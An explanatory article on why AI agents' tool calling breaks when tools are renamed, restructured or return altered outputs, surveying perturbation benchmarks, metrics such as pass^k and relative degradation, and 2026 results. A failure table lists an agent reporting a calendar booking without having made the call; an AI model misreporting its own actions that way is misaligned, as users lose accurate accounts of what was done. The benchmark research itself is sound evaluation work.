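# Brittleness in AI agents' tool calling and its relation to generalization failures

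## What is a tool call, and when is an agent brittle at it?

An AI agent is a large language model (a system that generates text one small piece, or token, at a time) connected to software through which it can search a database, edit a file or send an email. The model uses this software by making tool calls, which are structured requests that name a tool and give its arguments. Ordinary software carries out each request and returns the result to the model as text. Current agents do this well under familiar conditions, but many are brittle, meaning that they lose accuracy, sometimes a great deal of it, when someone renames a tool, rewords its description or changes the form of its results, even though the agent still has everything it needs for the task.

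Brittleness matters in practice because tools change. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* that providers retire and revise their interfaces, while most benchmarks keep the tools fixed. Brittleness also bears on the old machine learning question of whether a model has learned a skill or only the examples it was trained on.

### One call from start to finish

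Take an assistant with access to a calendar. On Monday, December 7, a user asks it to enter a dentist's appointment for Friday at three, half an hour. One of its tools has this definition:

```
name:         create_event
description:  Adds an event to the user's calendar.
schema:       title    (text, required)
              start    (date and time, required)
              minutes  (whole number, optional)
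```

The model receives only a tool's definition, not its code. The definition consists of a name, a description and a schema, which formally specifies the names, types and structure of the arguments the tool accepts. The harness is the software that connects the model to the tool's code. It gives the model the tool definitions, checks and runs the model's calls, and returns the results.

The harness starts by putting the definition into the prompt, the text that the model continues. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* explains that definitions go into the system message (the standing instructions at the top) in a syntax the model learned in training, and that they take up limited space in the prompt. Anthropic's *Implement tool use* gives the template for its Claude models: a line announcing that tools are available, format instructions, the definitions, and then the developer's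 own text. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* mentions definitions and results that fill more than 50,000 tokens before the agent reads a request.

Next the model generates text, and some of that text is a call. OpenAI (2025) documents the raw format for gpt-oss, its family of models with downloadable weights. The model writes a header with the tool's name as the addressee, a marker announcing that JSON follows (a common notation for structured data), the arguments, and a final marker at which the surrounding software stops the generation and runs the tool. For the dentist, the arguments would look like this:

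```
{"title": "Dentist", "start": "2026-12-11T15:00", "minutes": 30}
```

The model generates that line the same way it generates prose, and the line has the right format because training contained many lines in that format. Ronacher (2026), in *Better Models*, a programmer's account of a bug in a coding agent, stresses that a model generating calls without further constraint is only following a learned convention. The gpt-oss models depend heavily on this convention. According to OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations*, a prompt in the wrong format makes their calls worse and can cause cascading errors.

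The harness then finds the call by its markers, reads the arguments and checks them against the schema. If the model had added a field that the schema does not contain, such as `reminder`, a strict harness would reject the call and return an error message, and the model would usually try again. Some systems instead block such tokens during generation, which is called constrained decoding. If the call passes the check, the harness runs the tool. The model only emits a request and never runs anything itself, as Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains.

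Suppose the calendar returns a confirmation that the event was created and a notice that it overlaps with a team meeting. The harness appends this tool output to the conversation, and the model continues from the longer text with either another call or an answer to the user. The loop ends when the model writes a response without a call.

### Where a call can fail

Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ToolRobustBench*, divide the process into five stages, which the calendar example fits easily.

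| Stage | A failure in the calendar example |
|---|---|
| Choosing the tool | The model searches existing events, or reports a booking without having called anything |
| Reading the schema | The model writes `date` and `time` where the schema has `start` |
| Filling in arguments | The model enters Friday, December 18 |
| Interpreting the output | The model takes the warning about the overlap for a refusal and books a second time |
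| Finishing the task | The model looks up a free slot and stops there |

A call can satisfy the schema and still be wrong. *ToolMATH* (2026), a benchmark for long chains of tool use, therefore labels three errors separately: calls that violate the schema, calls with arguments of the right type but the wrong value, and calls to tools that do not exist. Software can catch a schema violation or a nonexistent tool immediately, but the schema doesn't contain the information needed to catch a wrong value, such as the fact that the dentist expects the patient on the 11th. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* gives a similar example, in which a user asks about the weather without naming a place and a weaker model fills in New York instead of asking for the location.

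An error at one stage can also cause an error at a later one. If the model should create an event but picks a tool for updating events, it will have to make up an event number, and the log will show a bad argument even though the original mistake was the choice of tool. Zheng and colleagues wrote a scorer that traces the visible symptom back to the earliest stage that could have produced it, since counting symptoms alone would attribute the failure to the wrong ability.

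Models differ in the stages at which they fail. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,000 tasks with 220 real tools and used a language model to diagnose the roughly 6,900 failures. In 36.7% of them, the problem was in the calls themselves: the model gave malformed arguments, chose the wrong tool, made no call, or didn't recover from an error. In the other 63.3%, the model misunderstood the task, misread or wrongly combined the outputs, or stopped too soon. OpenAI's o3 Pro made no call in 40.1% of its failures. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both since succeeded by newer models, seldom stopped early but combined the results wrongly in 19.8% and 25.0% of their failures, respectively. The tools were not altered in these tests, so the figures measure ordinary error rather than brittleness.

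### How models learn to call tools

A model learns the tool-call format and much of the skill of calling tools in training, so how it handles an unfamiliar tool depends on how it learned to use familiar ones. Most of that learning happens in post-training, the training that follows the initial training on large amounts of text. Developers mainly use two post-training methods, often one after the other.

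Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate recorded examples of correct behavior. For tool use, an example is a whole session with its request, definitions, calls and outputs. Training adjusts the model's parameters θ to make this quantity small:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(h,a)\sim D}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid h)\big]$$

Here *D* is the collection of examples, *h* is the session so far, *a* is the next recorded call or answer, and π<sub>θ</sub>(*a* | *h*) is the probability the model gives to *a* after *h*. The quantity shrinks as the model gives the recorded calls higher probability. It has no term for whether another call would have worked as well, or for sessions outside *D*. Lv and colleagues note that in standard practice every *h* comes from a session that went well, so the model gets no practice at what to write after something has gone wrong.

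Reinforcement learning (RL) has the model attempt tasks and adjusts it toward the attempts that earn reward. In GRPO, a widely used recipe, the model tries the same task several times, and training raises the probability of the attempts that scored above the group's average. Developers choose what to reward. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) builds on a recipe that rewards the correct tool name and parameters. Lv and colleagues reward a correct final answer in the correct format, and let the training tools return only a basic error code after a bad call. In both cases the model's own mistakes reduce its reward, whereas SFT on recordings doesn't address those mistakes. But the model can make mistakes only in the environment that the developers built, so if no tool there ever times out, the model is never rewarded for coping with a timeout.

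### Four ways tools can differ from training

A distribution shift is a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those it is used in. For an agent, the situation is the entire history *h*. A shift can therefore occur in any part of *h*, including the user's wording, and four kinds of shift concern the tools.

The simplest change is to rename the tool and leave its description and function as they were. For example, `create_event` might become `cal_add_v2` or, in the most severe version that Lv and colleagues built, a random identifier such as `Tool_2A3D`. A model that relies on the description should perform almost as well as before.

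Restructuring is a deeper change, because the old call or plan no longer works. For example, `start` might split into `date` and `time`, two tools might merge into one, or the tool that used to come first might now need the output of the tool that came second. Lv and colleagues also test tools that keep their name and arguments but behave differently, such as a calculation tool whose factor changes from 0.5 to 0.1 in the documentation.

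A tool's outputs can change even when its definition doesn't. The calendar tool might return a table when the model has only received JSON before, or it might return an empty reply, an error, or a notice that a new ID has replaced an expired one.

A new domain changes the requests, tools and outputs together and keeps only the structure of the task. In Lv and colleagues' example, the agent moves from looking up addresses to registering medical patients, but it still has to search, select and confirm.

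Whatever a tool returns becomes part of the agent's history for every later step, so misreading one result can cause mistakes throughout the rest of the session. When an image classifier misreads an unusual photograph, only that one answer is affected.

Such shifts do occur in deployment. Zhou and colleagues assembled 22 types of perturbation, meaning controlled changes intended to leave the task solvable, and linked each to a peer-reviewed study or to a fault that developers had reported in a widely used agent framework. In one report, a user's typo ended up in the name of a nonexistent tool and crashed the software that dispatches the calls. In another, two servers registered tools under the same name and the agent's software froze, a failure that is hard to attribute to the model.

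### What counts as brittle

An agent is brittle if it performs much worse after a change that leaves the task solvable from what the agent can see or ask for. If `create_event` is renamed `Tool_2A3D` but keeps its description, the agent can still book a dentist appointment, so a failure counts as brittleness. If the description is removed too, and the agent has no way to find out what the tool does, a failure is not evidence of brittleness. If the harness removes the tool and offers no substitute, the right response is to tell the user that the tool is missing.

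Brittleness is a loss of accuracy when something changes, so a single error rate can't show it. Suppose renaming the tools leaves one agent's task completion rate at 60% but lowers another's from 95% to 60%. Both agents now have the same error rate, but only the second is brittle. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides accuracy under the change by the clean score, which is the accuracy on the unaltered version, and caps the result at 1. The first agent gets 1 and the second about 0.63. How low the ratio must fall before the loss is "large" is a matter of judgment.

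*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes inconsistency from brittleness. Inconsistency concerns whether the same task, run several times, ends the same way, while brittleness concerns how performance changes under paraphrases, tool failures or a new schema. Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency by running each task repeatedly, taking the share of successes *p*, and averaging (2*p* − 1)² over the tasks. An agent that solves every task in exactly half its runs scores 0, while one that always solves half the tasks and never solves the others scores 1, although both fail half the time with no change to their tools. Inconsistency can be mistaken for brittleness if a test runs the agent only once before a change and once after, because an erratic agent may well do worse the second time by chance. Rabanser and colleagues found low consistency in all 15 models they tested,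 even with deliberate randomness switched off wherever a model allowed it.

An agent can also be brittle to one change and robust to another. Most models in that study scored close to the maximum under the tool faults and format changes tested, but their sensitivity to reworded instructions varied a good deal. A small edit can also do more harm than a larger one. For one model in *AgentPerturb* (2026), replacing a tool's description hurt performance more than removing a tool did.

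### From brittleness to generalization

A generalization failure is poor performance caused by a situation differing from those in training, not by the task being harder. A tester can observe brittleness from outside, but calling it a generalization failure is a claim about its cause.

When an agent has all the information it needs and still fails, unfamiliarity with the tool is a plausible explanation. Anthropic's advice to developers gives this some support. For a few common jobs, such as editing files, Anthropic publishes schemas on which it has trained Claude with thousands of successful sessions. It states that Claude calls these tools more reliably, and recovers from errors better, than with custom tools that do the same thing. However, Anthropic gives no figures, and custom schemas may also be clumsier, so unfamiliarity may not explain the whole difference.

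That last doubt applies widely, because a change can make a task harder while leaving it solvable. Splitting `start` into three fields gives the model more chances to make a mistake. An uninformative name removes a useful cue, and choosing among twenty tools with such names would be harder even for a model trained only on tools like these. Sometimes the failure comes from outside the model, because the harness freezes or the scorer still checks for the old name. Outsiders also usually cannot check a commercial model's training data, so they cannot be sure that a "new" tool was new to the model. Lv and colleagues avoided much of this problem by training a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on 6,050 examples that contained none of the variations in their test, though they had not controlled the model's earlier training. Separating the possible causes takes further tests, such as comparing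 an unfamiliar tool with a familiar one of equal difficulty.

An agent that generalizes badly can also look robust, because a benchmark's unaltered tools may not be the ones its model trained on. If those tools were already unfamiliar, the model's score on them will be low, and altering them may lower it only a little further.

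## How is the robustness of tool calling measured?

Measuring brittleness requires an agent's scores on both unmodified and perturbed tasks, but most published benchmarks give only the unmodified score. Their definition of success also affects the perturbed score, because a perturbation test usually reuses an existing benchmark's tasks and grader, and so misses whatever that grader misses.

### Benchmarks with unaltered tools

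Some benchmarks grade the call itself. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) checks the structure of each call instead of running every tool, so it can cover thousands of functions. For the dentist's appointment, such a grader would catch a `date` field where the schema has `start`, but it couldn't detect whether the event was added to the calendar. The fourth version gives more weight to longer tasks. According to LLM Reference's *BFCL*, a page on an independent score tracker, 40% of the overall score comes from web search and memory tasks, 30% from conversations with several turns, and the rest from simpler requests, including some that no available tool fits. The highest score on that page in late October 2026 was 77.5. The entry dates from April, and the tracker doesn't record which harness produced it, so the score is a weak guide to today's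 models.

The τ-bench benchmarks grade an agent by the state of a database at the end of a conversation. The agent plays a customer service representative, a second language model plays the customer, and a written policy limits what the agent may do. In the successor, τ²-bench, the customer can also act on the shared environment. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 87% for Qwen3-Max and 81% for GPT-5.2 on a quarter of the τ²-bench tasks, without added noise and with reasoning enabled. Both models now have successors.

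*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft and several universities, applies the same idea to a wider range of office work. It introduces ThinkingBox, a set of 507 workflows in retail, travel, car insurance, banking support and consulting. A run passes only if it makes exactly the required changes to the records, so an agent that refunds the right item but also edits another customer's order fails. In 30 of the tasks, the final message must also meet certain conditions. Many failed runs ended cleanly after a valid change to the records, so a grader that checked only the calls or the closing message would have passed some of them.

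Other benchmarks use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard through which software offers its tools to any agent. MCP-Atlas, for example, runs real MCP servers. Scale AI, which maintains it, splits the correct answer to each task into separate claims. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scores the agent's final answer 1, 0.5 or 0 on each claim, and the agent passes the task if the average reaches 0.75. The judge receives only the final answer, so it can't detect harmful or needless calls along the way. In October 2026, Muse Spark 1.1 led with 88.1%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 87.2%, but their margins of error, about two points each, overlap.

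At the end of 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had the top pass rate on Bandi and colleagues' leaderboard, 62.3%. The top rate has risen since then, partly because Scale AI changed the procedure in April 2026. It upgraded the judge, added retries for temporary tool errors, and replaced a limit of 20 turns with a budget of 100 calls. Under the new rules, Opus 4.5 scores 69.8%. The retries make the scores a fairer measure of ordinary skill, but they also remove some of the faults that a robustness test should include.

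Toolathlon consists of long workflows across realistic software applications and also checks outcomes. On a sample of 25 of its tasks, the ten recent models in *AgentPerturb* scored between 12% and 34%. The best of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, scores 61.9% on ThinkingBox and 81.8% on MCP-Atlas. Because one model's scores can vary this much, a clean score is hard to interpret without the name of the benchmark and its grading rule.

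### Repeated runs and pass^k

An average success rate doesn't tell a user whether the agent will succeed every time on the same kind of request. τ-bench therefore introduced pass^k, the probability that *k* independent runs of a task all succeed. If an agent makes *n* runs of a task and succeeds in *c* of them, the unbiased estimate is

$$\widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

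The pass^k estimate is the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain only successes. If an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 runs, its pass^1 is 6/8, or 0.75. For pass^4, there are 70 ways to pick four of the eight runs, and 15 of them avoid both failures, so the estimate is 15/70, or about 0.21. In contrast, pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* runs succeeds. Here pass@4 is 1, because any four of these runs include a success.

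A tempting shortcut is to raise the observed success rate to the power *k*, which gives 0.75⁴, or about 0.32. This estimate is too high on average, because raising a noisy rate to a power inflates the lucky results more than it shrinks the unlucky ones. Li and colleagues use it anyway, since the unbiased estimate is zero for every task with fewer than *k* successes and so barely separates models on hard tasks. With 20 runs and *k* = 20, a task with 19 successes adds 0.36 to the total under the shortcut and nothing under the unbiased formula. For Kimi-K3 the published pass^20 is 17.6%, but the model passed all 20 runs on only 68 of 507 tasks, which is 13.4%. The plain counts are easier to interpret:

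| Model on ThinkingBox | Average success | Tasks passed in all 20 runs | Tasks passed in no run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 31 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 differ by one point in average success, but Astra has more than three times as many tasks that it completes on every run, and far more that it never completes. A company could let Astra work unsupervised on tasks it is known to complete reliably. Kimi-K3 can complete almost every task at least once, which is useful only if someone can identify the successful run.

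None of this measures brittleness yet, since the tools stay the same in all 20 runs. But the simulated customer's wording varies from run to run, so an agent that is sensitive to phrasing will have a somewhat lower pass^k.

### Pairing each task with an altered copy

The standard way to test brittleness is to run the same agent on a clean task and on a version with one change, using the same harness and grader. If nothing else differs, the change must account for the average difference in success. But the grader has to accept legitimate adaptations, such as calling a renamed tool by its new name.

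Testers also need to run both versions several times. For example, if an agent solves every task with probability 0.75 and the change doesn't affect it, then with one run per version it will pass the clean version and fail the altered one on about 19% of tasks by chance. It will do the reverse on about as many tasks, so the average drop will be close to zero. But if a tester keeps only the tasks that the agent solved in its clean run, the agent will fail about a quarter of them in the altered run, which will look like an effect of the change.

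*RoTBench* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2024), an early example of the design, used 105 user requests and 568 tools, with four noisy versions of the tool definitions. The slight version misspells names. The medium version reverses them or replaces them with random strings. The heavy version either shuffles names among the tools, so that a weather tool may have the name of a translation tool, or adds required parameters. The last version changes both the tool names and the parameters. The descriptions still explain what each tool does, so a careful reader can find the right one.

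Ye and colleagues graded the agent's first call against an answer key in three steps (tool, parameter names, values), and a call that failed one step also failed the later ones. GPT-4 picked the right tool for 80.0% of the clean requests and 58.1% of those with combined noise. For human participants, the figures were 88.6% and 85.7%. The models are long obsolete, but the human comparison is still unusually good evidence that the altered tasks were solvable. The main results cover only the first call, so they don't measure whether an agent can learn from an error message.

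Later benchmarks let the agent finish the task. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) borrows a technique from software testing, in which a tester checks that two inputs with the same meaning lead to the same result. For example, two wordings of a request to book the cheapest flight should end in the same reservation, whatever calls the agent makes. The paper treats reliability as a function *R*(*k*, ε, λ), the average pass^k when requests are altered to degree ε and tool calls fail at a rate set by λ. Gemini 2.0 Flash's success rate fell from 96.9% on plain requests to 88.1% on requests with paraphrases, irrelevant details and mid-task corrections, and to 84.0% when roughly one in six tool calls also went wrong.

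The idea of varying all three quantities together is more useful than these numbers, which come from 20 tasks with two runs of each configuration. The only other model tested was GPT-4o. Two runs can measure pass^2 but not the longer streaks of successes that a business would care about.

AgentNoiseBench is much larger and covers 24 models. Wang and colleagues searched logs of real conversations between users and agents for kinds of noise that were both common and harmful. They chose user noise such as ambiguous or contradictory instructions, and tool noise including failed calls, truncated results, wrong information and irrelevant padding. They then had a language model inject this noise into existing benchmarks, including τ²-bench.

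The instructions to the noise-writing model were chosen by searching for those that did the most damage to a strong reference agent while keeping the task solvable. These instructions were then frozen and applied to every model. There is little sign that tuning the noise against one agent was unfair to that agent. The paper gives o3 as an example of a reference agent, and o3 lost less to tool noise on τ²-bench than any other model.

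Wang and colleagues also propose a stricter definition of success, which requires a correct outcome and no deviation caused by the noise at any step. This excludes lucky successes, but an agent also fails if it is briefly misled and then corrects itself, which is arguably what a robust agent should do. The scores below use the benchmark's ordinary grading.

### Points lost and share lost

Researchers report the damage in two main ways. With *C* for the clean score and *P* for the score after the perturbation, Zheng and colleagues report the drop in points, *C* − *P*. *AgentPerturb* reports relative degradation, 100(*C* − *P*)/*C*, the percentage of the original successes that the agent lost on balance. The two can rank the same models differently, as some of the AgentNoiseBench results for tool noise on τ²-bench show:

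| Model (reasoning on) | Clean | With tool noise | Drop in points | Relative degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 87% | 56% | 31 | 36% |
| GPT-5.2 | 81% | 61% | 20 | 25% |
| o3 | 70% | 57% | 13 | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58% | 31% | 27 | 47% |

Qwen3-Max loses the most points, but Gemini 2.5 Flash loses the largest share of its original score. The drop in points is useful in practice because it shows how many more tasks out of a hundred will fail. Relative degradation is better for comparing a strong model with a weak one, because an agent that starts at 20% can't lose 31 points however brittle it is. The two are easy to confuse. Gupta calls the fall from 96.9% to 88.1% an 8.8% decline, but it is a decline of 8.8 points, or about 9% in relative terms. The difference hardly matters near the top of the scale, but an agent that falls from 20% to 10% loses half its successes in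 a drop of only 10 points.

Relative degradation is unstable when *C* is small. If a model solves 3 of 25 clean tasks, solving one more or one fewer changes the denominator by a third. Neither measure shows how results changed on individual tasks. A net loss of three tasks could mean that the agent failed three it used to solve, or that it failed seven it used to solve and solved four new ones. The second pattern looks more like ordinary inconsistency, and only task-by-task results can distinguish the two.

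### Threats to validity

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews 27 papers on agent benchmarks and their failures, and lists invalid measurement as one of six recurring problems. Perturbation tests have all the usual weaknesses of benchmarks, and the perturbation itself may also make the task impossible.

Researchers have checked in different ways whether altered tasks can still be solved. The most direct check is Ye and colleagues' human baseline. Human accuracy at choosing a tool fell by 2.9 points, or three requests in 105, so few of GPT-4's extra errors can come from tasks that nobody could do. In *AgentPerturb*, a second language model reviewed each altered task, which takes less work but depends on that model's judgment. Wang and colleagues made solvability a constraint in their search, but one of their noise types is false information in a tool's output.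 If a tool returns the wrong price and nothing else in the environment contradicts it, even a perfect agent will be wrong. Such a case is fair only if the agent has a second source to check, and an average score doesn't show how often it did.

Rabanser and colleagues cite an earlier audit that found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. When they removed those tasks, accuracy rose significantly, but robustness did not reliably improve.

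One reason may be arithmetic. Suppose no agent can pass the 24 faulty tasks, and an agent's true scores on the other 26 are 80% clean and 60% perturbed. Over all 50 tasks it would score 41.6% and 31.2%. The drop shrinks from 20 points to about 10, but relative degradation stays at 25%. If a faulty key instead passes an agent whatever it does, those tasks add the same amount to both scores, so the agent looks more robust than it is on either measure.

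The simulated user's reliability can also affect the measurement. Li and colleagues had two language models check 19,390 of the simulated customer's replies in ThinkingBox for claims that the task didn't support. The models flagged 6.3% of the replies, though human reviewers agreed with only about half of the flags they checked. The share of replies flagged ranged from 0.4% in conversations with one agent to 23.9% in conversations with GPT-5.2. If even half of those flags are right, some agents had a less reliable customer than others.

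Sample size is a more common problem. For a success rate *p* on *n* tasks, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$$

Claude Opus 5 scored 32% on the Toolathlon sample, or 8 of 25 tasks. The margin of error is about 18 points either way, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 50%. Shrinking the margin to five points would take more than 300 tasks. Even a full benchmark may not separate the leading models. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports margins of about four points on APEX-Agents, the company's benchmark of professional work. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 49.6% and Fable 5 scored 45.0%, so their intervals overlap.

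Pairing helps because a task that is hard in both versions cancels out, but the result of a very small test can still be due to chance. Suppose an agent solves 8 of 25 clean tasks and 5 of the altered ones, with three losses and no gains. If the perturbation had no effect and each change were equally likely to be a loss or a gain, all three would go the same way a quarter of the time. With 105 requests, chance could also easily produce the rise in GPT-4's accuracy at choosing a tool from 80.0% to 84.3% under RoTBench's medium noise.

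Running the same tasks more times only partly makes up for having few tasks. Li and colleagues made 10,140 runs with Claude Opus 5 on 507 office tasks. If each run had been an independent task, the margin of error would be less than one percentage point, but the actual interval runs from 62.8% to 70.2% because there were only 507 different tasks. Repetition gives a better estimate of how the agent does on these tasks, but it doesn't show how typical they are of office work. Writing a dozen altered versions of each of 25 tasks has the same limitation.

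The hardest thing to check is whether the changes in a test resemble those that agents meet in use. A provider who renames a tool will usually choose another meaningful name, whereas RoTBench uses random strings and shuffled names. AgentNoiseBench takes its types of noise from real logs but tunes the wording to do the most damage, so its scores probably overstate the loss from noise of ordinary severity. Other tests may be too mild. Rabanser and colleagues found that their tool faults and format changes hardly affected most models, but they note that these cover only part of what a deployed agent will face.

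Making a test more controlled also tends to make it less realistic. Zheng and colleagues use small local tools with fixed outputs and single-step tasks, which makes every result reproducible but leaves out errors that build up over a long session. Changing one thing at a time makes a cause easier to identify, but a real update may alter names, structure and outputs together, and Zheng and colleagues found that the effect of two combined perturbations can't be inferred from their separate effects. An average score that weights timeouts and renamed tools equally reflects a deployment in which both are equally common, but few of these benchmarks have data on how common each one is.

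Rabanser and colleagues recommend running the same benchmark again over time, as databases move and interfaces change. This would test agents on real changes instead of invented ones. But a difference in scores would be harder to explain, because several things may change between runs, including the model if its provider updates it.

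## How much do current agents lose when conditions change?

When conditions change, an agent may lose almost none of its successes or more than half of them. In tests from 2026, rewording a request or renaming a tool usually lowered success rates by a few percentage points, while failed calls and damaged tool outputs often lowered them by 20 points or more. The loss also depends on the model, but general capability only weakly predicts robustness.

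Most of the numbers come from three studies. One tests agents on long office tasks and the other two focus on a single tool call, so their main figures aren't directly comparable.

### Long tasks with altered inputs

*AgentPerturb* tested ten models on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks, APEX-Agents and Toolathlon. APEX-Agents tasks come from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and are graded with partial credit. Toolathlon tasks are workflows graded pass or fail. All the models ran in the same harness, OpenAI's Codex command-line program.

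Each change affected one of four inputs: the user's request, the written procedures, the context carried over from an earlier conversation, or the tool definitions. For each input, a language model wrote one version with something essential missing, one with irrelevant additions and one with an error. Across these twelve kinds of change, every model had 300 altered runs per benchmark. If a change removed essential information, the agent could ask a simulated user for it.

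| Model | Capability index | APEX-Agents, clean → altered | Relative loss | Toolathlon, clean → altered | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 81.0 → 68.2 | 15.8% | 32.0 → 28.3 | 11.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 61 | 85.5 → 80.6 | 5.7% | 34.0 → 29.7 | 12.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 60 | 40.0 → 39.0 | 2.5% | 32.0 → 23.0 | 28.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 58 | 64.0 → 36.4 | 43.1% | 12.0 → 7.1 | 40.8% |
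| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 | 84.0 → 80.3 | 4.4% | 32.0 → 24.1 | 24.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 53 | 72.0 → 52.3 | 27.4% | 16.0 → 7.1 | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52 | 88.0 → 47.0 | 46.6% | 28.0 → 21.4 | 23.6% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 45 | 68.0 → 58.4 | 14.1% | 24.0 → 16.4 | 31.7% |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 42 | 64.0 → 54.1 | 15.5% | 16.0 → 8.3 | 48.1% |
| GLM-5.1 | 41 | 56.0 → 33.3 | 40.5% | 24.0 → 18.7 | 22.1% |

The capability index is a general score from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis.

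The average score fell 21.8% from its clean level on APEX-Agents and 26.4% on Toolathlon. The average of the ten models' individual percentage losses on Toolathlon is higher, at 29.9%, because several models with low clean scores lost the largest shares of their scores.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol had the smallest losses on Toolathlon, but it isn't clear which of the two lost less. Sol's clean score of 34.0% can't come from one run on each of 25 pass-or-fail tasks, since each task is worth four percentage points, and *AgentPerturb* doesn't explain the discrepancy. Sol's loss would be about 7% if its clean score were 32%, and about 18% if it were 36%. The 25 tasks are also the ones, out of Toolathlon's 79, for which all the runs finished within the computing budget, so they aren't a random sample.

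Most of these losses had causes other than changes to the tools. In the five models with a detailed breakdown, altered procedures caused the largest losses on APEX-Agents, by a narrow margin. On Toolathlon, missing information in the user's request caused by far the largest losses. Agents could recover by asking for the information, so much of the Toolathlon loss probably comes from those that went ahead without it.

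### False descriptions and unnoticed errors

A small edit to a tool definition can hurt an agent's performance a lot. *AgentPerturb* reports results by type of tool edit for only one model, Tencent's Hunyuan-3-High. Replacing a tool's description with a false one lowered the model's score by 21.1 points, and removing an option from a list of allowed values lowered it by 16.7. Removing a whole tool lowered it by 5.3 points, and adding a nonexistent one lowered it by 4.3.

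According to one of the false descriptions, a tool for reading text files accepted only certain file types. The tool also worked on other files, so an agent that believed the description never received an error message that could have corrected its belief.

These samples are small. The 21.1-point drop is a net loss of four tasks out of 19, and each of the other drops is a net loss of one task. The groups also contain different tasks, so a few more runs could change their order.

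Success rates also don't capture all of the damage. Hunyuan-3-High's successful runs used 73% more tokens on average after a change because a few runs became very long, though the median hardly changed. In one run from the study, the carried-over notes named the wrong tools, and the agent guessed at argument formats until one worked at the sixth step, whereas the clean run made the same call at the second step.

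Agents often continue as if nothing were wrong. *AgentPerturb* examines 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed an altered task after passing the clean version. In 27 of them, the model's reasoning showed no doubt about any value or conclusion. Two runs contained a brief doubt, and in the remaining run the model decided that it couldn't finish and stopped without asking the user. The most common first error, in 13 runs, was to accept a wrong value and carry it into the answer.

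In another example from the study, the agent had to calculate the value that an acquisition adds to the buyer. The change removed the buyer's valuation multiple from a plan, but the number still appeared twice in a slide deck that the agent could read. The agent left the multiple out of the formula and reported the purchase price, $2,097 million, instead of the correct answer, $5,871.6 million.

The audit covers only failures, so it can't show how often DeepSeek-V4-Flash noticed a problem and recovered. It may also have missed some failures, since only ten of the 30 it covers come from APEX-Agents, where the model's score fell by 41 points over 300 altered runs. That drop is equivalent to more than a hundred failed runs, though partial credit may explain some of the difference between the two counts.

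### Damaged outputs in a single call

In ToolRobustBench, Zheng and colleagues used much shorter tasks, each built around one call to one of 16 small local tools. On average, seven models succeeded on 97.9% of the unaltered tasks. Across all the changes, their success rates ranged from 66.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 76.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Changes to the tool definitions lowered success the least. The models succeeded on 93.0% of tasks with renamed tools and on 92.7% of those with more abstract descriptions. Even with the most severe changes to the definitions, the average success rate was about 84%. Vague, distracting or contradictory requests lowered success to 77.3%. Problems while the tool was running, such as timeouts and unreliable error messages, lowered it to 68.8%.

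Models did worst when tool outputs were altered, with an average success rate of 45.5% and none above 57%. In these tests, the tool runs correctly, but the model receives a result with renamed fields, missing or outdated values, or several competing answers.

However, some of these tasks had no recoverable answer. Agents had their lowest success rate, 14.2%, when outputs were missing evidence. A human checked 60 of these outputs and could recover at least part of the answer from all 20 of the mildest cases, but from only 7 of the 20 most severe.

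Even so, impossible tasks don't explain the main result. Without the missing-evidence tests, average success on altered outputs would be about 56%, still the lowest of the four groups. Success was only 46.0% when the change renamed, reordered or regrouped the fields of a result, which should leave all the information in place. In 25 of the 48 mildest missing-evidence cases, none of the seven models found the right answer. The comparison with the human is a little unfair to the models, because they had to give the exact answer while the human got credit for partly correct answers.

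Zheng and colleagues also tested five pairs of changes together, and the combination often reduced success more than either change alone. At medium severity, average success was 44.8% for the pairs and 62.1% for the more harmful member of each pair on its own. At the highest severity, the figures were 20.0% and 29.2%. The worst pairs combined confusing tools or a contradictory request with an output that contained competing answers. These pairs make it unclear what the model should look for, and the model then has to choose among several results. Two pairs had higher success than their more harmful member alone at one level of severity, but each model ran only 16 tasks per combination.

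### Rival tools and failed calls

AgentRobustBench, by Zhou and colleagues, tests 21 mostly small models, including OpenAI's o4-mini and two models the researchers trained with their own method, ToolRL-DR. The open models have between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. The benchmark applies 22 kinds of change, in four groups, to 199 single-turn requests from five older benchmarks.

Typos and rewordings, in the request or the tool definitions, lowered scores by about 3 points on average. Adding a second tool with the same name, or a similar tool with a different purpose, lowered them by about 15 points. The average drop was about 41 points when the model had to choose between near-identical tools with different advertised costs or speeds, and about 29 points when the first call returned an error.

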